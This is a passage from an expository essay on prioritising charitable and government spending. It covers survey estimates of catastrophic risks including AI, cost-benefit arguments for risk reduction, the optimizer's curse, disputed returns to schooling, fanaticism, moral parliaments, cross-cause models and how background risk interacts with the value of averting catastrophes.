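| AI | 1 in 10 | 5 or 10 percent for extinction or similar loss of control (median of AI researchers) |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | 7.6 percent that an engineered disease kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 (Metaculus) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 11 percent for a thermonuclear war before 2070 (Metaculus) |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | |

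Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only about 0.1 percent, because humanity would probably recover. Forecasts of the same event also differ. One estimate of the annual chance that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis leads to nuclear war between the United States and Russia ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 percent, which is 2 to 39 percent over a century.

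The survey of AI researchers is the largest source of expert opinion on any of these threats. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, reports that the survey covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They answered three differently worded questions about extinction or permanent loss of control, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent. The survey shows that concern is common in the field, but AI researchers aren't necessarily expert forecasters. Shulman and Thornley also point out that small changes of wording had an implausibly large effect on answers to an earlier survey. Forecasting communities have more practice at prediction, but nobody can check their predictions for 2100 for decades.

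In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, Ord reported that the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were no longer on the worst path and scientists had narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He reported that the risk from nuclear war had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear risk had withdrawn. That withdrawal also made the problem more neglected, so an additional dollar may now do more good.

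Ord saw mixed changes in pandemic risk. Scientists had produced Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected at least two, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic and risky virus research continued. The changes in AI risk were mixed too. Companies were racing each other, but governments had started to pay attention, and the leading systems had become language models, which Ord noted were not inherently agents that pursue goals. Developers have since turned those models into agents, so this is less reassuring now. Ord gave no new estimates, saying that none had changed much, and Leigh's lecture in May 2026 still used those from 2020.

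### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley use these probabilities to argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it cares only about people alive today. The legal scholar Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in a 2004 book, but Shulman and Thornley propose a specific package of measures and estimate its cost.

They combine Ord's figures of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war into a 17 percent chance over a century of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85 percent per decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. These estimates may be too high, because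 Ord's figure for AI also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. These items would cost about $320 billion over ten years, and Shulman and Thornley allow $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Each of 330 million Americans has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, so the cut would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

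The benefit-cost ratio is therefore 1.6. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if only their benefits are counted. These assumptions are mostly cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the ratio above 5. Also using the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate raises it above 20.

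All these ratios depend on the size of the cut, and the only support for that figure is a thought experiment. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. To break even, it would need to do so in about 1 in 1,600, which means removing roughly 3 percent of the risk they estimate. That seems a modest requirement to somebody who accepts their estimate of 1.85 percent, but if the risk over ten years is 0.1 percent, the package would have to remove more than half of it to break even.

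The argument is stronger for the part of the package that deals with pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad happens about once a century, so the yearly chance is about 1 percent, and lowering it to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost less than that. Whether they would prevent a fifth of such pandemics is again a judgement, but the figures for the chance and the harm here come from past events.

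A good use of American taxes isn't necessarily the best use of a donor's money. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, so at $400 billion the package costs $80,000 per life. With the larger cut of 0.5 points, it costs $16,000 per life, still about three to five times GiveWell's usual range. Parts of the package could be much more cost-effective than the whole. Work on AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and if it provided a fifth of the 0.1-point cut, it would save lives for at most $10,000 each. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much each part contributes, so a donor can't use their figures to choose which part to fund.

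### Spending against AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with a similar calculation. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to almost 6 percent of output per person each year. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during Covid-19, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

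It would be worth paying $100,000 only for something that removed the whole risk. Jones therefore built a model in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before:

remaining risk = δ × (1 − φ) + δ × φ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how well the spending works. In the main version, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The model implies that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output on the problem every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

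Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In 33 percent it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages look much too high by the model's own values. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income and lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Since the model values a life at 180 years' income, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years' income. The March 2025 version seems to compare the risk reduction from all ten years of spending with the income lost in just one year. With all ten years of costs included, even the first dollar spent buys only about 60 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the main version would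 be zero.

Spending against AI risk could still be worthwhile, depending on how well it works. In Jones's main version, $400 billion, or about 1.4 percent of a year's output, would lower the risk by 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum, spread over three threats, would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, twenty times as much. If money reduced AI risk at that rate, the first $400 billion would be worth more than ten times its cost, using Jones's value of life. Neither rate is based on measurements of what safety research has achieved.

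### Why economists neglected extinction

Economists have long studied wars, recessions and floods, but few have studied human extinction. Leigh attributes this to their methods, which suit small changes, risks with a known price and outcomes within a familiar range. They also tend to assume that income recovers after a disaster, whereas extinction would reduce all later income and wellbeing to zero. Nor can anyone calculate the chance of extinction from past frequencies, as an insurer can for house fires.

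Leigh also gives reasons why governments and companies spend too little on prevention. People who haven't been born can't vote or pay for their own protection. A country that makes its laboratories safer bears the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each government has an incentive to leave the work to others. Companies profit from more capable technology, while much of the benefit of making it safe goes to other people. Politicians who prevent a disaster also have no visible result to show voters.

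These reasons for neglect are unrelated to whether money would help, so there may still be cheap ways to reduce the risk. But they don't show how much more governments should spend. Cooperation could close some of the gap. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points. It would fail their most cautious test for the United States alone but could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

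### Counting future generations

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Shulman and Thornley attribute the best-known argument for counting those future lives to several philosophers, including Bostrom (2013) and Greaves and MacAskill (2021). Its premises are that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. If all three are true, an existential catastrophe would be far worse than the deaths it caused directly.

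Newberry estimates that about 100 trillion people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. In the opening example, the less effective $10 billion programme cut the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points and saved lives at $125,000 each. If we include those future people, it saves a billion lives on average, at $10 each. If humanity spreads through the solar system, Newberry's estimate rises to 10^27 people, and the cost per life becomes too small to mean much.

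The choice also affects which threats matter most. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an existential catastrophe from AI, and it could kill billions of people. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore take both very seriously. But survivors of a nuclear war would probably rebuild, so most future generations would still exist. Someone who cares mainly about those generations should instead compare the chances of existential catastrophe, which Ord puts at 0.1 percent for nuclear war and 10 percent for AI.

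Each premise is open to dispute. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't harmed by that. Leigh accepts that this view has a point but finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. Discounting also makes future people count for little, though Leigh notes that a 5 percent rate would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. The argument also requires people to accept gambles on tiny probabilities, and it assumes that humanity will survive other threats long enough to have so many descendants.

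RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values all present and future lives at $50,000 each, or $150 quintillion in total, and concludes that it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike. That is more than nine times the output of the world economy. The figure is so high partly because of the yearly chance of extinction it implies, 1 in 200,000. According to Newberry, an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 150 million years, and Newberry's calculation gives such an impact a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. With those figures, the sum falls to $10 billion a year. But for a threat with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing extinction, the same value per life would justify spending $150 quadrillion a year.

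### Keeping future generations out of government policy

Shulman and Thornley want to reduce existential risk but think governments should not base their policy on this argument. One reason is that acting on it would place too great a burden on people alive today. A government that took it literally might pay scientists not to develop risky technologies and build sealed underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Most voters don't care enough about the existence of future generations to accept that, so a democratic government could not keep such a policy going. People who campaigned for it would probably fail and might lose the public's trust. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, is based largely on what citizens are willing to pay, and American agencies already use it for major regulations.

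Their other reason is that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much. The best ways to protect future generations, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, also save lives now, so a government would fund them anyway. Further measures would then reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance and a detection network would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25.

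The example shows that returns diminish, but not that what remains is small. The second measure still halves the remaining risk, and someone who counts trillions of future lives would value that highly. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would be left after a government had funded everything that passed its tests. Their claim that the gap is small is plausible at today's low levels of government spending, but harder to assess at higher levels.

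Cost-benefit analysis also gives little support to refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, because refuges would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund them up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. People who care about future generations could try to persuade citizens to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should not press governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

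Some evidence suggests that people can be persuaded to see human extinction as uniquely bad. In one survey, 23 percent of respondents judged it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today. But respondents gave up nothing by answering, so the survey doesn't show how much tax anyone would pay for a refuge.

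## When the estimates are weak or the values disputed

A programme can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because somebody overestimated it. Suppose a funder studies ten equally good programmes, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The funder will pick the programme with the highest estimate, and that estimate is almost certainly too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises even when none of the estimates is biased.

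### How large the disappointment is

Suppose the estimates have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 100 lives. If a funder chooses the programme with the highest estimate from three equally good ones, that programme will save 85 fewer lives on average than estimated. With ten programmes to choose from, it will save 154 fewer.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen programme's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The funder picks the programme with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the programme that is really best. The chosen programme's true value is no higher than the best programme's. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best programme's error, which averages zero.

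The effect is smaller when the programmes really differ. If three programmes are 100 lives apart and the typical error is also 100, the funder picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the winner by an average of 54 lives. The 2006 paper put that last figure at only 22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation. Shared errors also do less damage. If every estimate uses the same value for a year of life, a mistake in that value mostly raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't push one to the top.

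If all the estimates are equally reliable, the funder should still choose the programme with the highest one, but expect less benefit than estimated. The choice goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a funder comparing 30 programmes. Their true effects had the same average and spread, but the estimates for half of them, the "speculative" ones, had errors four times as large as those for the rest. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A funder who ignored every speculative programme would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

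### Correcting for weak evidence

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before seeing the estimate. For bell-shaped distributions, the calculation is

corrected value = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of true values among programmes of this kind, and e is the typical error of the estimate. When e is large, w is small and the corrected value stays close to the prior. In the table, the prior is 1 and the funder compares two programmes.

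| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | 4 |
| Typical error | 5 | 1 |
| Corrected value if true values have a spread of 1 | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Corrected value if true values have a spread of 5 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

With a spread of 1, the estimate of 10 gets a weight of only 1/26, while the estimate of 4 gets a weight of 1/2, so the order reverses. If programmes of this kind vary a lot, an estimate of 10 is less surprising and should get more weight. Programme A ranks higher again once the spread exceeds about 3.3. Someone who thinks a few programmes are vastly better than the rest will therefore adjust the estimates much less than someone who thinks most are similar, and the two may choose different programmes from the same evidence.

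### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, used this reasoning to defend GiveWell's preference for well-tested charities. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. A beer-rating website turns that intuition into a formula by adding ten imaginary reviews at the average rating, 3.66, to every beer's score. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

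Karnofsky objected to multiplying several guesses and treating the result as a charity's expected benefit. Donors who do that have no reason to reward a charity for publishing its results, since a charity with a good story and no data can score just as well. Lowering the estimate somewhat for caution may not be enough either. Suppose somebody claims that a gift will do X times as much good as a typical good deed, and the error in the claim is as large as the claim itself. With a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1. A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

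In a comment on the post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but objected that Karnofsky had conflated whether to maximise expected benefit, which Ord thought fairly uncontroversial here, with how to calculate it. Ord also denied that the bell curve, which makes enormous benefits almost impossible, suits extravagant claims. If instead the chance that a claim is true falls only tenfold each time the promised benefit rises a hundredfold, the expected benefit still grows tenfold at every step.

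Another commenter, David Barry, showed that the estimated cost of saving a life through a typical charity depends heavily on how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5 percent. If most such charities differ by up to a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500, compared with $260 if they differ by a factor of only ten.

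Nobody has good data on that spread, so Karnofsky relied on an intuitive prior instead of a formula. In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a former GiveWell analyst argues that the correction works for organisations with long records of predictions and results, which funders rarely have. The analyst considers Karnofsky's approach ordinary good judgement and argues that calling it a statistical adjustment lends it false authority. The analyst recommends assessing projects with several different models and favouring work whose results funders can observe. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* adds that the danger may be greatest in comparisons between causes, since estimates for AI safety research are much less certain than those for the short-term benefits of cash grants.

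titotal points out that relying on intuition doesn't avoid the optimiser's curse, because a funder who ranks projects by gut feeling also tends to pick the ones it has misjudged. GiveWell makes no general correction for the curse, but it adjusts particular estimates. Its case for treating children for worms depends almost entirely on one experiment, whose participants went on to earn much more as adults, and GiveWell multiplies that gain by 0.13. It also expects its detailed checks to catch many errors. titotal doubts that this is enough, because two programmes can receive equal scrutiny and still differ greatly in uncertainty. But adding a full correction on top of the 0.13 would penalise the worms estimate twice for the same weakness.

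Like the Copenhagen rankings, the correction favours programmes that researchers have already studied, so a funder may miss good new ones. The funder can reduce that risk by paying for better evidence before it decides.

### One disputed number: what a year of school is worth

A single input can move a project up or down a ranking, even when researchers have studied that input for decades. Most estimates of the benefits of education depend on how much an extra year of school raises later earnings. Comparing people who stayed in school with people who left is misleading, because abler students tend to stay longer. Economists therefore study laws that raised the school-leaving age and forced some children to stay.

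Clark and Nielsen (2026) collected 79 estimates from such laws in *The Returns to Education*. On average, the estimates put the gain in earnings from an extra year of schooling at 8.2 percent. Clark and Nielsen argue that the true figure is between 0 and 3 percent, because researchers and journals tend to discard studies that find no gain or a loss. An earlier version (2024) had 66 estimates and concluded that the return was "close to 0".

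Clark and Nielsen rely on two patterns. First, less precise studies report larger gains, as one would expect if imprecise studies get published only when they find a large gain. Extending that trend to a perfectly precise study gives a return of about 3 percent. Second, many estimates fall between 0 and 4 percent, but few fall below zero. If the estimates should form a symmetrical bell curve, many negative results must be missing, and filling them in moves the centre towards zero. Clark and Nielsen also report a standard correction for publication bias, which gives 6.0 to 6.4 percent, but they think it misses part of the bias.

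In *The Returns to Education*, a comment on Clark and Nielsen's paper, Crawfurd (2026) applied about ten standard corrections to the same data, and most gave a return of 5 to 6 percent. Clark and Nielsen's figure of 3 percent comes from counting every study equally. Giving precise studies more weight, as is usual, raises it to 6.5 percent. Crawfurd also tested their curve-fitting method on 200 artificial datasets in which the true return was 6 percent and no results were missing. The method's median estimate was 2.75 percent, and none of its estimates reached 6 percent.

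That test is damaging, though it doesn't show how real returns are distributed. Crawfurd drew the artificial returns from a lopsided curve, so it shows that the method fails if real returns are lopsided too. The choice of weights is also debatable. Returns differ greatly between countries and reforms, and a few large studies dominate if precise studies get more weight. One of Crawfurd's methods gives only 2.6 percent in its recommended form, which uses equal weights.

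Other evidence gives Crawfurd some support. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, checked 5,057 hypotheses that economists had registered before running randomised trials. Eight or nine years later, results were public for only 42 percent of them, but the researchers found little sign that null results were more likely to be missing. Those were trials rather than studies of school-leaving laws, so the comparison is indirect. Patrinos and Rivera-Olvera (2026), in *Education and Earnings in Europe*, used new data on school-leaving laws in 16 countries and found that an extra year raises earnings substantially. A return of 5 to 6 percent is the better-supported figure for now. Clark and Nielsen have written a reply to Crawfurd, according to the Center for Global Development's *School Pays, Even If There Is Publication Bias*.

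A hypothetical school programme spends $100 to give a pupil one more year of school, and the pupil then works for 40 years at a basic wage of $1,500 a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, each percentage point that the extra year adds to earnings raises the programme's benefit-cost ratio by about 2.6, which could affect its place in a ranking.

| Effect of a year of school on earnings | Benefit-cost ratio |
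|---|---|
| 8.2 percent (uncorrected average) | 21 |
| 5 to 6 percent (Crawfurd) | 13 to 15 |
| 0 to 3 percent (Clark and Nielsen) | 0 to 8 |

A health project with a ratio of 10 would rank below the school programme on Crawfurd's figures and above it on Clark and Nielsen's. The order changes at a return of about 3.9 percent. Most of the studies concern pupils whom the law forced to stay in school, so a funder considering building schools where there are none would also have to ask whether either figure applies.

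### Tiny chances of vast benefits

Better data could eventually settle the argument about schooling, but would help much less in judging a project that has almost no chance of success and would do almost unlimited good if it succeeded. If Newberry's figure of 10^27 future people is right, a $1,000 gift with a 1 in 10^20 chance of securing that future would save 10 million lives in expectation, while the same gift to a malaria programme saves less than one. Anyone who maximises expected benefit would have to choose the first gift, even if its chance of success were a million times smaller. Philosophers call this willingness to trade a sure benefit for a minute chance of a huge one "fanaticism".

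Ranking by expected benefit can give strange results, but so can the alternatives. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. The devil then offers a hundred years, with the chance cut by another thousandth, and keeps making offers of the same kind. The first swap seems good, and each later one looks as good as the one before. But after 50,000 swaps the person holds a ticket with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of giving any extra life, and will almost certainly die that day.

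Someone who wants to avoid that ending has to refuse a swap at some point, turning down ten times the benefit to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and in its full form it means refusing the drop however large the benefit becomes. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the last but that the final ticket is not better than the first. People with such preferences can't rank their options, because the ranking would be circular.

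A simple way to be timid is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. The answer then depends on how people divide up an action. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package against catastrophes would have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one. A $1,000 share of it has about a 1 in 400 billion chance of making the difference, so the rule would approve the whole package but reject each $1,000 contribution to it.

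Another way is to cap total value, so that extra lives count for less and less as the total grows. This stops vast numbers from dominating, but it makes the value of saving a life depend on how many good lives there have already been. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism can make the right choice today depend on facts about an ancient civilisation that nobody can now affect. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism, though odd, may be easier to accept than the alternatives.

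Correcting for weak evidence removes some of these cases, since many promises of vast benefits have no evidence to support them. It can't remove them all unless the funder is almost certain that vast benefits are impossible. Most funders instead limit how much of their money they allocate based on any one line of reasoning.

### Separate budgets for separate values

Open Philanthropy adopted an approach it called worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of values combined with broad beliefs about the world. One might count only people alive today, another include farm animals, and a third give great weight to future generations. The funder gives each worldview it finds plausible its own budget and looks for the best grants by that worldview's standards. Open Philanthropy tried to equalise marginal returns within health and development, but a funder cannot do this across worldviews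 that have no common unit.

Suppose a funder with $100 is unsure how much animals matter. The funder thinks a dollar spent on animals has a 50 percent chance of doing ten times as much good as a dollar spent on health, and a 50 percent chance of doing none. If a dollar spent on health does one unit of good, spending everything on animals has an expected value of 500 units, and an equal split has an expected value of 300. By splitting the money, the funder gives up 40 percent of the expected benefit to guarantee that at least half of the money does some good.

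Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, gave several reasons to accept that drawback. Returns diminish within each area, which favours spreading the money. A funder that works in several areas learns more, and can change course more easily if it changes its mind. Sharing the money may also be fair, because if each view were represented by a person who didn't yet know how much money they would control, those people might agree to share it. However, none of these reasons determines how large each share should be. A funder that sets the shares by judgement still faces the hardest question when it sets budgets, rather than when it chooses grants.

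A funder that keeps its budgets strictly separate can also miss good bargains, so Open Philanthropy has a rule for outlier opportunities. The funder should make a grant if it would do an unusually large amount of good according to one view, and paying for it would mean only a modest, ordinary loss according to another. Suppose a campaign for hens would achieve fifty times as much as a normal animal grant and would use a thousandth of the health budget. The funder can approve it without deciding how many hens are worth one child, because the rule compares each gain or loss with what is normal for that view.

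The rule is vulnerable to views on which almost everything looks like an outlier. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, Karnofsky's "cluster thinking" deals with this by limiting the weight of any single argument. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty gets no more weight than one that it is ten times as promising. This protects the funder from wild claims, but the funder would lose most of the possible benefit if the larger figure were right.

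### Moral parliaments

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely the funder thinks it is to be correct, and the delegates vote or bargain over what to do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to compare causes, released an online version in 2024 that lets users choose the views, the seats and the voting rule.

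The voting rule can matter as much as the seats. Suppose that a parliament has three groups, which score three projects out of 10.

| View | Seats | Bed nets | Hen campaign | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 45 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Animals | 35 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Future generations | 20 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The next table shows how different rules would divide the money. Under the bargaining rule, the parliament spends nothing unless the groups agree. They raise each group's score to the power of its share of the seats, multiply the results, and choose the split with the highest product.

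| Rule | Bed nets | Hen campaign | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group decides | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each group spends its own share | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Highest average score wins | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Bargaining | 9% | 20% | 71% |

Pandemic prevention is the first choice of only a fifth of the seats, but it does well under averaging and bargaining because the largest group also likes it. Its average score is only slightly higher than that of bed nets, 5.4 to 5.05. If the largest group scored pandemic prevention 5 instead of 6, bed nets would win under every method.

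Letting the largest group decide ignores more than half the parliament. Averaging requires someone to choose a common scale for the views. Capping every score at 10 treats the best outcome for each view as equally important, but a delegate for future generations might say that trillions of lives deserve a far larger number. Accepting that number would let vast benefits dominate again, which the parliament was meant to prevent. Bargaining needs no common scale, but its result depends on what happens if talks fail. If each group could take its own share of the budget instead, the largest group would reject the deal in the table, since it scores 5.2 under that deal and 5.7 under separate shares.

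### Comparing everything in one model

Funders can use a cross-cause model to estimate the value of health, animal and catastrophic-risk projects in one unit, instead of giving each area a separate budget. Rethink Priorities released one in 2023. Users can change its assumptions about how much animals can feel, how long humanity may last, and how much risk of achieving nothing they will accept.

The value of helping a hen depends on its welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst lives it can experience, relative to the same gap for a human. In 2023 Rethink Priorities put the median for chickens at about 0.33, with a plausible range from 0.002 to 0.87. The next table applies those figures to an imaginary campaign in which $1,000 improves 10,000 years of hens' lives by a tenth of their welfare range. It compares the campaign with health grants at Coefficient Giving's bar of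 $100 per healthy year, and with the less effective of the two imaginary $10 billion programmes against extinction described earlier. Results are in healthy human years, or their equivalent, per $1,000.

| Assumptions | Health | Hens | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens at 0.002, present people only | 10 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Hens at 0.33, present people only | 10 | 330 | 0.3 |
| Hens at 0.33, plus 100 trillion future people | 10 | 330 | 7,000 |
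| The same, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that those people would otherwise exist | 10 | 330 | 7 |

Each project comes first under at least one set of assumptions. The hen project overtakes the health project at a welfare range of 0.01, well within what Rethink Priorities considers plausible. The programme against extinction moves from last place to first if future people count, and back to last if humanity will probably die out soon anyway. No trial could measure any of these inputs directly.

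Attitudes to risk can also change the ranking. In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities found that campaigns to free hens from cages did well under nearly every attitude to risk she considered, given the organisation's estimates of welfare ranges. The ranking of work on existential risk varied much more with the attitude chosen, because most such projects will probably make no difference. Someone who strongly dislikes that prospect will rank them low even if they have the highest expected benefit.

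A donor can't use a model of this kind to find the best cause without first deciding what to value. The model is more useful for working backwards from a ranking to the beliefs that would justify it. A donor who prefers bed nets to hen campaigns can see that this requires a welfare range below 0.01, or some other reason to give hens less weight, and can consider whether they believe it. But the model requires a number for everything, including matters on which the donor may have no settled view, and the precise-looking results can hide how little supports them.

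In 2025, ten organisations concerned with priorities, including GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had the equivalent of about 198 full-time researchers comparing projects within a single cause, but only about four comparing projects across causes. Cross-cause models are also subject to the optimizer's curse, in which the projects ranked highest tend to be those whose benefits were overestimated. The curse should be strongest where a model compares well-tested health programmes with much more speculative ones, as Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model does, but titotal looked for a discussion of it in that model and found none.

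## Why threats have to be weighed together

Most estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe consider one threat at a time. Newberry's figures for asteroids, for example, would be the same whether the chance of nuclear war was 1 percent or 50 percent. The other threats are called background risk, and they can change the value a great deal. Background risk makes averting any one catastrophe more valuable when catastrophes make people poorer, but less valuable when they could end humanity.

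### Two catastrophes that halve consumption

Martin and Pindyck start with a two-period case, today and a later date. People consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later if there were no catastrophes. But two catastrophes are certain to happen in between unless people prevent them, and each halves consumption. If people avert neither, they will consume a quarter of a unit later. They can avert either one by giving up a fixed share of their consumption in both periods.

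The model scores each outcome as −(1 ÷ consumption today + 1 ÷ consumption later), so a score closer to zero is better. This formula sets η, the rate at which extra income loses value, at 2. Economists also call η risk aversion.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption later | Score if averting is free | Score if each costs 35 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| One | 0.5 | −3 | −4.62 |
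| Both | 1 | −2 | −4.73 |

Giving up a share w of consumption divides the score by 1 − w. If people pay 40 percent to avert one catastrophe, the score is −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5, the same as doing nothing, so 40 percent is the most they would pay. They would pay at most 60 percent to avert both, because −2 ÷ 0.4 is also −5. At a price of 35 percent, each catastrophe looks worth averting on its own, and averting both is better than averting neither, but averting only one is best.

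The reason is that averting the first catastrophe reduces the value of averting the second. If there had only ever been one catastrophe, people would have paid at most 33 percent to avert it. A second one in the background raises that to 40 percent, because it would leave people poorer and each further loss would hurt them more. Once they have averted one, the background risk is gone, and the other is worth only 33 percent of what they have left. It costs 35 percent, so they should accept it. (If the second payment were 35 percent of their original consumption, they would give up 70 percent in total, and averting both would be worse than averting neither.)

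### Choosing a set of threats

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, several kinds of catastrophe strike at random, can strike repeatedly, and reduce consumption permanently each time. For each threat, w is the largest share of consumption people would give up forever to remove it, and τ is the share that removing it would cost. The model converts both into changes in wellbeing:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

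K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

The best set of threats to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

When several threats are averted, the benefits add together but the costs multiply. Averting nothing has a value of 1, so when η is 2, a value of 1.41 is as good as averting nothing and having 41 percent more consumption forever.

Suppose there are three threats and η is 2. People would give up half their consumption to remove the first threat, and removing it would cost a third of their consumption. They would give up 37.5 percent to remove either of the other two, each of which would cost 20 percent to remove. Then B is 1 and K is 0.5 for the first threat, and B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each of the others.

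| Threats averted | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 | 1.41 |
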